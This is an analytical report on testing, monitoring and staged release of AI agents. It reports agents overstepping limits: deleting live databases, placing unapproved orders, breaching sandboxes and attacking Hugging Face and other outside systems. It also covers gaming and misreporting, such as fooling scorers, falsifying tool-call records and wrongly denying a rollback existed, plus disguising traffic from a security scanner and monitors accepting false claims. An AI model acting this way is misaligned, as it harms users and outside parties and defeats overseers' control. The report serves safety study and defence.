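Automatic review also fails at times, and let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. It missed 12% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research built to defeat it, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. That recommendation is consistent with the experiment only if such changes are rare enough for people to give each one proper attention. Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual actions, though many of those rejections probably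 reflect preferences about the work rather than worries about safety.

Agents' work becomes harder to review properly as its volume grows. An OpenAI employee who runs 71 hours of agent work a day and spends eight hours reviewing it has less than seven minutes for each hour of work. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues on OpenAI's coding team had already written in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that coding agents quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly check.

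For the refund agent, spending two minutes reviewing each of 10,000 daily requests would take 333 hours a day, or more than 40 full-time staff. The shop could use that time to process the refunds by hand. Referring only 5% of requests for review would take about 17 hours a day, which two or three people could manage. But the shop would then depend on its software to refer the right 5%, and on each reviewer to stay careful through about 200 requests a day.

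Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed combine referral with random checks. A language model scores its confidence in each answer, and low-confidence answers go to an expert. Experts also check a random sample of the high-confidence answers, where they can find mistakes that the scores missed. If the shop's staff checked 100 random refunds a day and found no errors in a month, those 3,000 clean results would support an error rate below 1 in 1,000. This assumes that the staff recognise wrong refunds, which the shop could test by planting some. Random checks are useful for measuring errors but prevent few of them, because a reviewer who sees 1% of refunds can stop only about 1% of the wrong ones.

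### What developers disclose

A team that buys an agent instead of building one depends partly on the developer's published tests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition of an academic survey of such documentation, covers 30 widely used general-purpose agents, with information up to 31 December 2025. The researchers found no published internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about outside testing for 23. They looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, and 135 of the 240 entries were blank. They found published capability benchmark results for nine agents.

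Only ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a system card (a developer's report on tests and risks) that covered the agent itself. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* quotes a researcher who complains that many developers focus on the underlying language model and disclose little about the agent built on it. A report on the model is a poor substitute, since CLAWSBENCH found that the same model could behave more or less safely depending on its scaffold.

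The gaps were largest for enterprise platforms, which businesses use to build their own agents. About 66% of their safety entries were blank, compared with 44% for chat products. On some of these platforms, once a person has set up an agent, it can start work whenever an email arrives or a database changes, with nobody involved. HubSpot's platform requires approval of actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it. Seven of the 13 enterprise platforms described optional guardrails that customers could configure but did not mention a sandbox.

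Enterprise developers more often published certificates for data security and legal compliance. These certificates can indicate whether a supplier stores customer records properly, but not how often its agent would refund the wrong person.

A developer with a blank entry may still have tested its agent. Staufer and colleagues used only public information and developers' replies, and just four developers sent substantive comments. Some disclosures have improved since the cutoff, including Anthropic's on human and automatic approval. But customers can't assess private results, even from thorough tests. A shop that bought one of the less documented platforms would have to run most of the tests for wrong refunds itself.

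## Failures in live use and release in stages

Some faults that developers' tests miss become known only when an agent fails in live use. Replit, OpenAI and PocketOS, a small software company, have each been involved in a well-documented failure since the start of 2025. In all three cases, the agent took a step its user hadn't asked for, and no software outside the model stopped it.

### A database deleted during a freeze

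Replit is a service whose agent builds and runs software from requests in ordinary language. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using it to build a web app for a database of business contacts. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. He had also declared a "code and action freeze", but the agent deleted the live database. Fortune (2025) reported that this erased data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

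The freeze evidently didn't remove the agent's ability to change the live database. If Replit's software had withdrawn that permission during the freeze, the same mistake would have produced only an error message.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that it could not undo the deletion. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback covering database changes, and the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Replit recovered the data. Replit's chief executive apologised. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* lists separate databases and safer rollback among the company's fixes.

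### An unwanted grocery order

OpenAI's Operator, launched in early 2025, carries out tasks in a web browser. Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post asked it to find cheap eggs for delivery and gave it the logins to several grocery services, which gave it access to the credit cards saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. Instead, it switched to Instacart and placed an order. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* lists the cost as $31.43 and notes that Fowler had requested only a price comparison.

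OpenAI's launch announcement, as quoted by Futurism, said Operator "should ask for approval" before submitting an order. OpenAI admitted to The Washington Post that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards and "occasionally" failed to send confirmations, and promised stricter confirmation requirements. The safeguard was probably weak because the model itself had to recognise when to ask. A payment step that waited for Fowler's approval, whatever the model did, would have stopped the order.

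### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The losses were more serious in April 2026, when a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental businesses. The company's founder described the incident about 30 hours later (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. When its credentials did not match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file.

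Crane had created that token to manage web addresses, but it gave full control of the company's account at Railway, the firm that hosted the database. One request deleted the volume in nine seconds. The volume turned out to hold the live data, and the backups were deleted with it.

The agent's instructions prohibited guessing, and prohibited running irreversible version-control commands unless the user asked. Read literally, the second rule didn't cover storage volumes. A written list of prohibitions will always have such gaps, but a token that could only manage web addresses would have blocked the deletion even if no one had foreseen it.

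The next morning, a Saturday, rental customers arrived to collect cars and the businesses had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, its employee Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The permanent loss was therefore much smaller than Crane had feared.

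Railway's website already held deleted volumes for 48 hours so that users could change their minds, but its programming interface, which the agent used, did not. A week after the deletion, Railway announced the same delay for the interface in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). It also began delaying the deletion of backups. Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be restricted to particular tasks. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but accepted that Railway's process for creating tokens made it easiest to end up with one that was too broad.

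According to Crane, the first response from Railway's chief executive included the words "We have evals for this." Railway tests its own built-in agent, which has to submit destructive changes for the user's review. But Cursor's agent called Railway's API directly instead of going through that agent, so the tests and review had no effect.

### Model errors and missing boundaries

In each of these failures, the model misjudged what its user had authorised, and the surrounding software let it act on that misjudgment. An investigator can separate the model's error from the missing boundary by asking what would have happened if a careless employee or a faulty script had sent the same command. At PocketOS, the command would still have deleted the database.

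Companies can use this reasoning to play down the agent's part. In December 2025, an Amazon service that tracks customers' cloud spending was interrupted. Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls", which it said could cause the same problem with any developer tool. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that the AI tool had the same permissions as the engineer operating it, and that the engineer did not need a second person's approval. Both accounts can be true. Amazon responded by requiring a colleague's review for access to live systems, which would have been a sensible rule before it had any agents. Agents make the rule more urgent because they attempt more actions and, as Abdelwahab observes, their actions are more loosely connected to what somebody asked for.

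Even perfect access controls would not prevent some failures. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for consumers, in September 2026, and by November people had downloaded it more than 10 million times. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal posts in which Meta staff reported disturbing messages from the agent. Muse reminded one employee to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. During a chat about fishing weather, it gave another employee the balances of two bank accounts that weren't his.

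The Signal reminder came from real access to notifications. *An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reuters reproduced the reminder on an Android phone, where Muse had this access, but not on an iPhone. Meta said that Android users must opt in, although an employee had found the access switched on by default. A member of Meta's AI team said the model had made up the bank balances in response to built-in prompts to engage users between sessions. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real. If Meta's explanation is right, removing Muse's access to notifications would stop such reminders but not the invented balances, because the model can make up numbers without that access. Meta would have to change the prompts or the model, then test whether it invented balances less often.

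### Why incidents don't give a rate

Other companies can learn from a well-documented failure which weakness to look for, but they can learn almost nothing about how often such failures happen. The same news story could appear whether an agent deletes a database once in 1,000 sessions or once in 100 million.

Public reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate because they don't give the total number of failures or runs. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells data security, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. If those came from a million runs, the rate would be about 1 in 5,000, and if they came from a billion, about 1 in 5 million. The number of unreported failures is just as uncertain, and whether a failure gets attention may depend on who reports it. Lemkin and Crane were founders who posted about their losses on X, and Fowler writes for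 a national newspaper. *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post by johanstivenrengifo on Railway's support forum, reported that Railway's built-in agent had deleted a database after a request to analyse a connection error. The post got no public replies, and nobody has verified it.

First reports can also be wrong about the harm, as they were at Replit and PocketOS, where the databases were later recovered. The agents' own explanations deserve particular caution. Crane published what he called a written confession, the agent's list of the rules it had broken. But a model asked why it did something will write a plausible answer whether or not it describes the actual cause, and Replit's agent was wrong even about whether a rollback existed. Logs of the commands, the token and its permissions are much better evidence.

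A company that runs an agent can calculate its own failure rate, because it knows how many requests the agent handled. The shop using the refund agent would need to record every run and check a random sample, since customers who receive too much money rarely complain.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) gives an unusually full account of what went wrong with a new model. OpenAI had trained the model to work unattended for very long periods, and the model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The company allowed its staff limited use of the model under monitoring and soon saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. When a sandbox blocked the model, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

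In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post results only to OpenAI's internal chat, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to post them on a public website. The sandbox should have prevented this, but after about an hour the model found a weakness in it and published its result. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other contestants had already seen the method and built several record-breaking entries on it. Nobody was harmed, but OpenAI couldn't undo the disclosure.

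In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions, and it tried to obtain them even though they were private. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, the model disguised what it was sending from the scanner and told its user that it was doing so. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was no longer enough, because a series of steps that each look acceptable can produce a result nobody would approve.

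OpenAI paused internal access and turned the observed failures into new tests. It had found that models tended to lose track of their instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to retain them better. It built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions. If the model appears to be getting around a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also gave users better tools for inspecting long sessions.

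Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

This is good evidence that limited use can reveal faults that tests miss, but weaker evidence that the repairs worked. OpenAI didn't publish the number of replayed cases, and the replays weren't exact, because the model acts partly at random and the company couldn't fully reconstruct the original conditions. A monitor that misses 14% of such cases could still get a perfect result on 20 replays. "Low severity" was also OpenAI's own judgment. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission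 to stop on a machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out.

Several weeks without a serious incident is also a short record. Scientific American reported that agents using OpenAI models, including an unreleased one, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test that same month.

Once developers train a model to pass tests built from past failures, a pass no longer shows how the model would handle an unfamiliar situation. OpenAI says that improvement on its new tests led to safer behaviour in real use, but a cautious team would still reserve some incidents for testing only.

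### Releasing an agent in stages

OpenAI could pause easily because few people had access. Staged release applies the same idea to customers by expanding an agent's user base, permissions or autonomy in steps, each monitored and reversible. The table shows how the shop might do this for its refund agent, with illustrative thresholds.

| Stage | Effect on customers | Reason to stop | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
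| Trial on past requests | None | Any proposed payment to a stranger | Correct the agent and start again |
| Shadow running on live requests | None | Any such proposal, or disagreement with staff on over 2% of requests | Switch the agent off |
| 1% of customers, refunds up to $20 | About 100 requests a day | One payment to a stranger, or seven staff corrections in a day | Send these customers to staff |
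| All customers, refunds up to $20 | About 10,000 requests a day | Five payments to strangers in a day | Return to 1% |
| All customers, refunds up to $100 | The same number, with larger payments | Losses above $700 in a week | Restore the $20 limit |

In the trial on past requests, the agent works through old cases in a simulated shop, and a program compares its decisions with what staff did. Three days of records give 30,000 cases. But the old conversations contain only customers' replies to staff, so if the agent asks a question that no employee asked, somebody has to simulate the customer's answer. The records also contain few attempts to trick an AI agent, because customers were writing to people.

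In shadow running, the agent receives a copy of each live request and proposes tool calls, which the scaffold records but doesn't execute. Staff continue to serve the customer. This tests the agent on current products, prices and complaints. At 10,000 requests a day, a 2% disagreement rate would leave 200 cases for somebody to examine, some of which will be staff mistakes. The comparison can't detect mistakes that the agent and staff both make. Shadow running also can't test how the agent handles the results of its own actions, such as a payment that times out after going through.

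Only real use can test that, and a 1% share limits the damage. With about 100 requests a day and a $20 limit, the agent can pay out at most about $2,000 a day. The shop should choose these customers at random, because volunteers may be more patient or more technically skilled than the rest.

A small share of traffic also produces evidence slowly. At 100 requests a day, the 30,000 clean trials needed to support a rate of 1 harmful error in 10,000 would take 300 days. Few teams would wait that long, so most of the statistical evidence has to come from the two earlier stages. The 1% stage is mainly for finding kinds of failure that those stages could not produce.

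The shop should set its thresholds before anyone has a reason to explain away bad results. Suppose the agent handles 100 requests a day and the shop expects staff to correct 2% of them. If the shop pauses the agent at seven corrections in a day, chance alone would trigger a pause on only about one day in 250. If a fault raised the correction rate to 10%, the same threshold would have about an 88% chance of stopping the agent on the first day. A single payment to a stranger is serious enough to justify a pause. Even an agent that makes such payments at an acceptable rate of 1 in 10,000 requests would have about a one in four chance of triggering that pause in a month, so a pause should start an investigation and need not end the project.

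Adding users and expanding permissions at separate stages makes faults easier to trace. If the shop admitted every customer and raised the limit to $100 on the same day, it could not tell whether a rise in losses came from new kinds of requests or from thieves attracted by larger payments.

Restoring the old software stops new errors, and for the refund agent this takes minutes if staff are still available to take over. Undoing what the agent has already done is often much harder. PocketOS would still have had no bookings even if it had switched its agent off immediately. Each stage therefore needs its own means of repair, such as a delay before payments leave or a backup that the agent can't reach, and somebody should practise using it before the stage begins.

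### Fixing the version

The results of each stage apply only to the version that went through it. An agent's version consists of the exact model, its instructions and settings, the tools, the scaffold and the rules that enforce its limits. The shop should record all of these and change none of them during a stage. If its supplier offers both a dated model and a general name that always refers to the newest model, the shop should use the dated one. Otherwise the supplier could replace the agent's model at any time.

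Meta's defence of Muse shows how easily evidence from different versions gets mixed up. According to Ma (2026), in *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*, a spokesperson said that testing by employees helps Meta build privacy safeguards, and that employees have different versions of Muse from the public's. The public version may therefore lack some faults that employees reported, and a month without complaints from employees would be only partial evidence that the public version was safe.

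When the shop wants a newer model, it can first test it on its collection of past failures, then run it in shadow beside the old one, and then give it 1% of customers. A correction to one sentence of the instructions might need only the first two steps. The old version should stay ready until the new one has passed every stage. Suppliers eventually withdraw old models, so the shop has to start this process well before the withdrawal date, or it will have no old version to return to if the new one fails. An urgent security fix can't wait for a month of trials, so the shop can install it immediately and reduce the agent's permissions until testing is finished.

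### Users as test subjects

Staged release raises an ethical problem. The first 1% of customers face faults that the company hopes to fix before releasing to everyone else, and they may not know they are taking this risk. In medicine, people normally have to consent to that kind of risk.

The people harmed may not be the agent's users. The people waiting for rental cars had no part in PocketOS's decision to use a coding agent. A few days after its public launch, Muse negotiated the sale of a user's belongings, gave the buyer the user's home address and arranged a collection without the user realising that anyone was coming. Sood (2026) notes in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that the user may already have given Muse permission to do this. The buyer had no say in the matter, whether or not the user had given permission.

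OpenAI replies that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, because test conditions never perfectly match real use. If that is true, any company that releases an agent is experimenting on its customers, and releasing it to everyone at once makes the experiment larger. The long-running model's failures support this argument, since OpenAI's existing tests had missed them and it seems unlikely that any list written beforehand would have included them all.

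The argument doesn't excuse failures that ordinary engineering would have prevented. Companies could have known before release that a token for managing web addresses shouldn't be able to delete a database, and that a freeze should block changes. The argument also doesn't explain why users should bear the losses that a company learns from.

How well staging protects people also depends on how the shop finds faults. Suppose the refund agent has a fault that harms 1 customer in 1,000, and complaints take two weeks to arrive. In that time, a full release would harm about 140 people, while a 1% release would harm one or two. But if the shop investigates only after five complaints, at least five people will be harmed under either plan, and the staged release will just take longer to reach that number. Staging prevents harm when the shop actively looks for faults, for example by checking the first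 100 refunds each day.

On balance, staged release is easier to defend than releasing an agent to everyone at once, provided that the faults detectable in earlier stages have been fixed. The shop should tell customers that they are dealing with a new agent, let them choose a person instead, and repay any losses promptly. Letting people opt out makes the sample less representative, but that is an acceptable tradeoff for consent. Repayment can't undo the disclosure of a home address, so the shop should withhold customers' addresses from the agent until there is much stronger evidence than a small trial can provide.

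## Research tests that harmed outside systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents under test had acted against real people and organisations who knew nothing about the tests. All three had switched off some of the safeguards in the public versions of those models.

### Why testers switch safeguards off

Developers test a model's dangerous abilities before release so that they know how strong its safeguards need to be. One of OpenAI's hacking tests is ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a known type of weakness in software. Released models come with classifiers, programs that screen requests and responses and block this kind of work. If they were left on, ExploitGym would mostly measure the classifiers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports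 that when the company ran its own classifiers over records of similar tests, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (short pieces of text), while the model was still reading its instructions. A developer that stopped the test there would learn nothing about what the model could do for someone who got past the classifiers.

This is a good reason to switch off a filter that refuses hacking tasks, but not to weaken the sandbox or leave the agents unwatched. An agent can still solve its task inside a sound sandbox, with a monitor that stops only out-of-bounds actions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that running without the usual safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained."

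### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report traces its incident to training runs in May. The agents were supposed to have little or no internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal store with a shared login. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from online files it couldn't reach. It tried to get to the internet through the store and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board, which OpenAI had not intended.

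| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | An internal team saw some of the messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store during ExploitGym tests | Staff investigated an alert and decided that the run could continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Staff found the takeover, rebuilt the store and restarted hacking tests |
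| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because it had not noticed |
| 19–20 July | Took control of some of OpenAI's own research systems | Staff investigated an alert, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

OpenAI had warnings in May, June and early July. The repairs on 5 and 6 July fixed the weakness that staff had found, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the message board was. Within about a day of the restart, agents got back on the internet through a different weakness. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led it to respond earlier.

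Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins that people had left exposed online, and it posted them to the message board. Over the next three days, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the company's live servers, obtained internal passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling a single server process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also stored stolen material in an account belonging to a user of another company, and took over a customer's application on the cloud service Modal.

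Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer concerned about its own data. The two companies matched their evidence on 20 July. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing for cyber defence.

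### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

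Most of the trouble began with tasks that had no proper solution. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were told that only the intended method would count, but those with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer and recruited others to help. Many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical, but joined the attack anyway because it would help the group.

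The two accounts differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes agents that went looking for solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since many had already concluded that their tasks had no solution. Hiding the answers better would remove much of the incentive if OpenAI is right, but would do little if Wijk and colleagues are right. In that case, removing the impossible tasks would be more useful.

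The investigators worked unpaid at OpenAI for six days and focused on 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the company's response and how the behaviour arose in training. They couldn't run the internal model themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, and it removed some context about how that model was trained and used. They say the text notes any other cut that was important to their conclusions.

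The investigators also had far too much material to read. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of at least one tool call, although every case the investigators found was a small and obvious experiment. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did in July, but the only detailed account of why the earlier warnings had no effect comes from OpenAI.

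### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 past test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents across six runs. All occurred during capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. Irregular, an outside firm, had built the exercises. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

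In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. The model took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to Anthropic's later assessment, it also deleted records. In its reasoning, the model recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it in less than an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used passwords from that system to get into the company's database. In the last of the six runs, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

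Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, well below the 1 harmful error in 10,000 that the refund agent's shop might accept. But a wrong refund costs the shop at most $100 of its own money, while each of these incidents gave an agent access to the systems of an organisation that had not consented. The low rate also makes the problem hard to notice. An evaluator that made only 1,000 such runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one incident, and probably less, because four of the six came from the same exercise.

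In August, while collecting transcripts for an independent review by METR, Anthropic found some that its first scan had left out. Among them was a record of a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after trying to abandon its task. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This seventh run can't simply be added to the other six to get a new rate, because it wasn't among the 141,006 runs.

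In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models, because Claude had been told that everything was simulated. It withdrew much of that explanation in September, after researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run from various points with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says that its models showed recklessness and a bias towards interpreting evidence in ways that let them continue.

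The internal model's decision to stop also seems less reassuring, because when Anthropic replayed that run from the point where the model had stopped, it stopped again only about 5% of the time.

### AISI's deliberate internet access

AISI deliberately gave its agents open internet access, because it tests what a capable human attacker could do with a model, and such an attacker would have the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5.

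In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut down all the runs within about an hour. The institute found no harm but acknowledged that in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented it. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, citing AISI's technical report, says that some of Mythos's internal guardrails kept it from more extensive hacking.

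One in five is thousands of times higher than 4 in 100,000. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is a reason not to treat either as a fixed property of Claude. The rate depends on the model, the task and what the agent can access.

### A breached boundary, a misconfigured one and an absent one

| Tester | Boundary | Most direct repair |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Breached: agents found unknown weaknesses in a shared service | Several separate layers of isolation |
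| Anthropic | Misconfigured: a supposedly closed connection was open | Check the connection before every test |
| AISI | Absent: testers allowed open internet access | Permit only the destinations that the task needs |

None of these repairs alone would have covered all three cases. A stronger sandbox would not have helped AISI, because its agents never tried to escape. OpenAI's agents created their own connection, so checking for an open one would not have stopped them.

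The testers shared two weaknesses. None had a monitor that watched the agents' work in real time and could stop it. In each case, at least some agents also faced tasks that they could not complete as intended, or wrongly believed that they could not. ExploitGym had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. Some of Claude's fictional targets were unreachable, and a faulty prompt led some of AISI's agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. An impossible task gives a persistent agent hours to try things that nobody planned for, but that doesn't excuse the behaviour, since agents in other AISI runs broke the rules even when they had everything they needed.

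Other evaluators may have avoided the problem. METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its own tests found no evidence of agents hacking anyone. That is encouraging but far from conclusive, because Anthropic's first scan missed a case.

### OpenAI's claim about its production guardrails

OpenAI argues that the guardrails on its products would have detected the Hugging Face attack. If so, the incident would be weak evidence about the agents that customers use.

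Part of its evidence is that its classifiers flag the agents' ExploitGym work as high-risk. They almost certainly do, but they would also flag an honest attempt, because the task is to write an attack. These flags don't show that the classifiers would detect an agent leaving its sandbox during ordinary work. The agent that tried to get out on 8 May was filling in a spreadsheet. Anthropic has simulated software and data-engineering tasks that an agent can't finish without crossing a boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it about 60% of the time, while the newer Mythos 5.1 almost never did.

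OpenAI also gave its models the instructions and scaffold of Codex and ran the hacking tests again. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into outside systems fell to less than 1% of its previous level. The same reduction would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent found the 14 logins. But so few agents might never have built a message board to share them on.

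OpenAI replayed some of the attack transcripts through Codex's automatic reviewer, which would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. But a replay can't show what an agent would have done after being blocked. When Anthropic tested blocking with Mythos 5, the model often attempted something similar and was blocked again.

In Anthropic's own tests, some guardrails worked much better than others. Its classifiers would have stopped all three incidents it tested. The automatic reviewer in Claude Code would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's, possibly because the reviewer's instructions tell it to allow hacking exercises. A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards accepted Mythos 5's written claim that everything was simulated, and flagged only about 1% of its actions. The monitor flagged about half when the model's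 written reasoning was removed.

OpenAI's claim is therefore plausible for hacking tasks and much less certain for other work. Wijk and colleagues could not check it, because safeguards were outside their remit. The claim is also about detection, and on 27 June OpenAI detected its agents' misbehaviour but the staff on call let the run continue.

### New standards for research environments

OpenAI has since changed what happens after an alert. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, by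 contrast, the staff on call needed a reason to stop the run.

OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference (running the model) that it monitors. The company has also required stronger sandboxes for code that models write, and network controls designed to stop one compromised service from opening a route to the internet.

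Agents spread through Hugging Face over 13 hours, but 15 systems installed Mythos 5's package in less than an hour. Alerts can't prevent harm that happens that quickly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that responds when an agent tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

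Anthropic also set conditions for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards, and follows them itself. Testers should verify before every test that the sandbox is closed. They should first have the model try to escape, under close supervision, and confirm that each task has a solution. Prompts should state which targets are allowed and give the limits as instructions. For example, a prompt should say "You should not access the internet", which still applies if the connection is open, rather than "You do not have internet access", which may turn out to be false, as it did for Claude.

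These rules fill a gap in Anthropic's earlier security work. In April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It says this work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. AISI has made similar changes. It is adding live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable, and its staff must now justify internet access for each test.

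### The cost to research and the risk to outsiders

OpenAI says that the new standards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and in mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had "critical" hacking abilities, and that it also paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

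Monitoring only slightly weakens the evidence that a test with a fixed budget provides. If inference is the main expense and monitoring adds 20% to it, a budget for 30,000 runs pays for 25,000. By the rule of three, observing no failures then supports a failure rate below about 1 in 8,300 instead of 1 in 10,000.

Pauses are more disruptive, and they delay safety research along with everything else, because a team can't find out how to make an unreleased model safer without running it. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If testing slows down and releases don't, the public would also be at risk from models that nobody had examined properly. A developer that pauses its tests should therefore hold back the release as well, so that the company bears the consequences of the delay.

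Tighter isolation can also make tests less informative. Anthropic rebuilt its capture-the-flag incidents in a simulation and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake, so the test can't establish what they would do on the real internet. AISI had chosen open access partly to avoid this kind of doubt. Less informative tests may also lead a developer to underestimate a model's abilities and release it with safeguards that are too weak.

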